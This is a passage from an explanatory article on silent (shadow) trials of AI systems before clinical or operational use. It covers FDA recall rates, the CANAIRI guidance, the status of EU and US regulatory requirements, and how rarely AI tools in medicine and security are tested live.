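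Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined whether devices with better evidence cause fewer problems later. Recalls affected 7.8% of the 218 devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of the 505 devices with one. Much of this gap may have causes other than testing. For example, devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, the team estimated the chance of a recall within a year for one typical kind of device at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

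### What researchers recommend

Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is an international group developing guidance on silent trials in healthcare. McCradden and colleagues founded it partly because they think hospitals use silent trials too rarely and too narrowly. They want the trials to assess fairness to local patient groups as well as accuracy, and to involve patients. According to Adelaide University, McCradden, who leads the project, would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine.

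The burden of a silent trial is small compared with the harm a bad system can do, so there is a good case for requiring one. But the requirement should come after the guidance, because without an agreed standard almost any silent trial would satisfy it.

Other guidance only partly fills the gap. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on medical AI. Only 11.4% called for rigorous validation that matched the system's intended use, and about a quarter addressed human oversight.

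The rules and recommendations had the following status in early December 2026:

| Measure | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approved plan and time limit for real-world tests of high-risk systems before sale | EU | Required, though it is unclear whether this covers shadow tests |
| Human oversight, logging and other high-risk duties | EU | Required from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Equivalence to a device already on sale | US, 510(k) route | Required |
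| Prospective trial of a medical device | US | Recommended by the FDA |
| Silent trial before clinical use | Anywhere | Recommended by CANAIRI's founders and by Martin-Loeches and Cai |
| Alarm budget agreed in advance | Anywhere | Recommended by Martin-Loeches and Cai |

### How common is live testing?

Live testing seems to be rare, but the available figures don't count shadow tests directly. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised in the United States (2.5%) to registered trials. They found the trials through registry numbers in the FDA's device summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary didn't mention. They would also have missed a hospital's own silent run of a product it had bought, since hospitals often don't register these. But the 34 can also include trials in which doctors saw the output, and four of them were retrospective (they used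 past data).

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a test. Ren and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices (56%) on an earlier version of the same FDA list, but such a study need not be a registered trial or run on live data.

In computer security, Ndichu and colleagues found that only 9 of 87 core studies had used real alerts from a security centre or tested a system in operation. Of the other 78, 65 used public test data and 13 used simulations or very limited data. The category containing the nine studies doesn't separate shadow tests from replays of stored alerts or from systems whose output analysts could see. One of the nine tested no system and only measured the alerts a centre received.

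Public test data can make a security system look far better than it would be in service. In two widely used collections, about a fifth of the records are attacks, whereas the study that measured real alerts could link only about 0.01% of those alerts to attacks. If a system had 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, 96% of its alarms would be correct on the test data, but only about 1% would be correct in the centre that study measured.

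An earlier review found 75 silent trials in medicine from 2015 to 2025, which is the nearest thing to a direct count. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) classify studies that ran a system live but hid its outputs as a separate group, but their stricter search found only 18 studies of all kinds. Both reviews cover published work, and a hospital that runs a system silently for two months and then decides against it has little reason to write a paper. The true number of shadow tests is therefore probably higher, and the unpublished ones may well include more failures.
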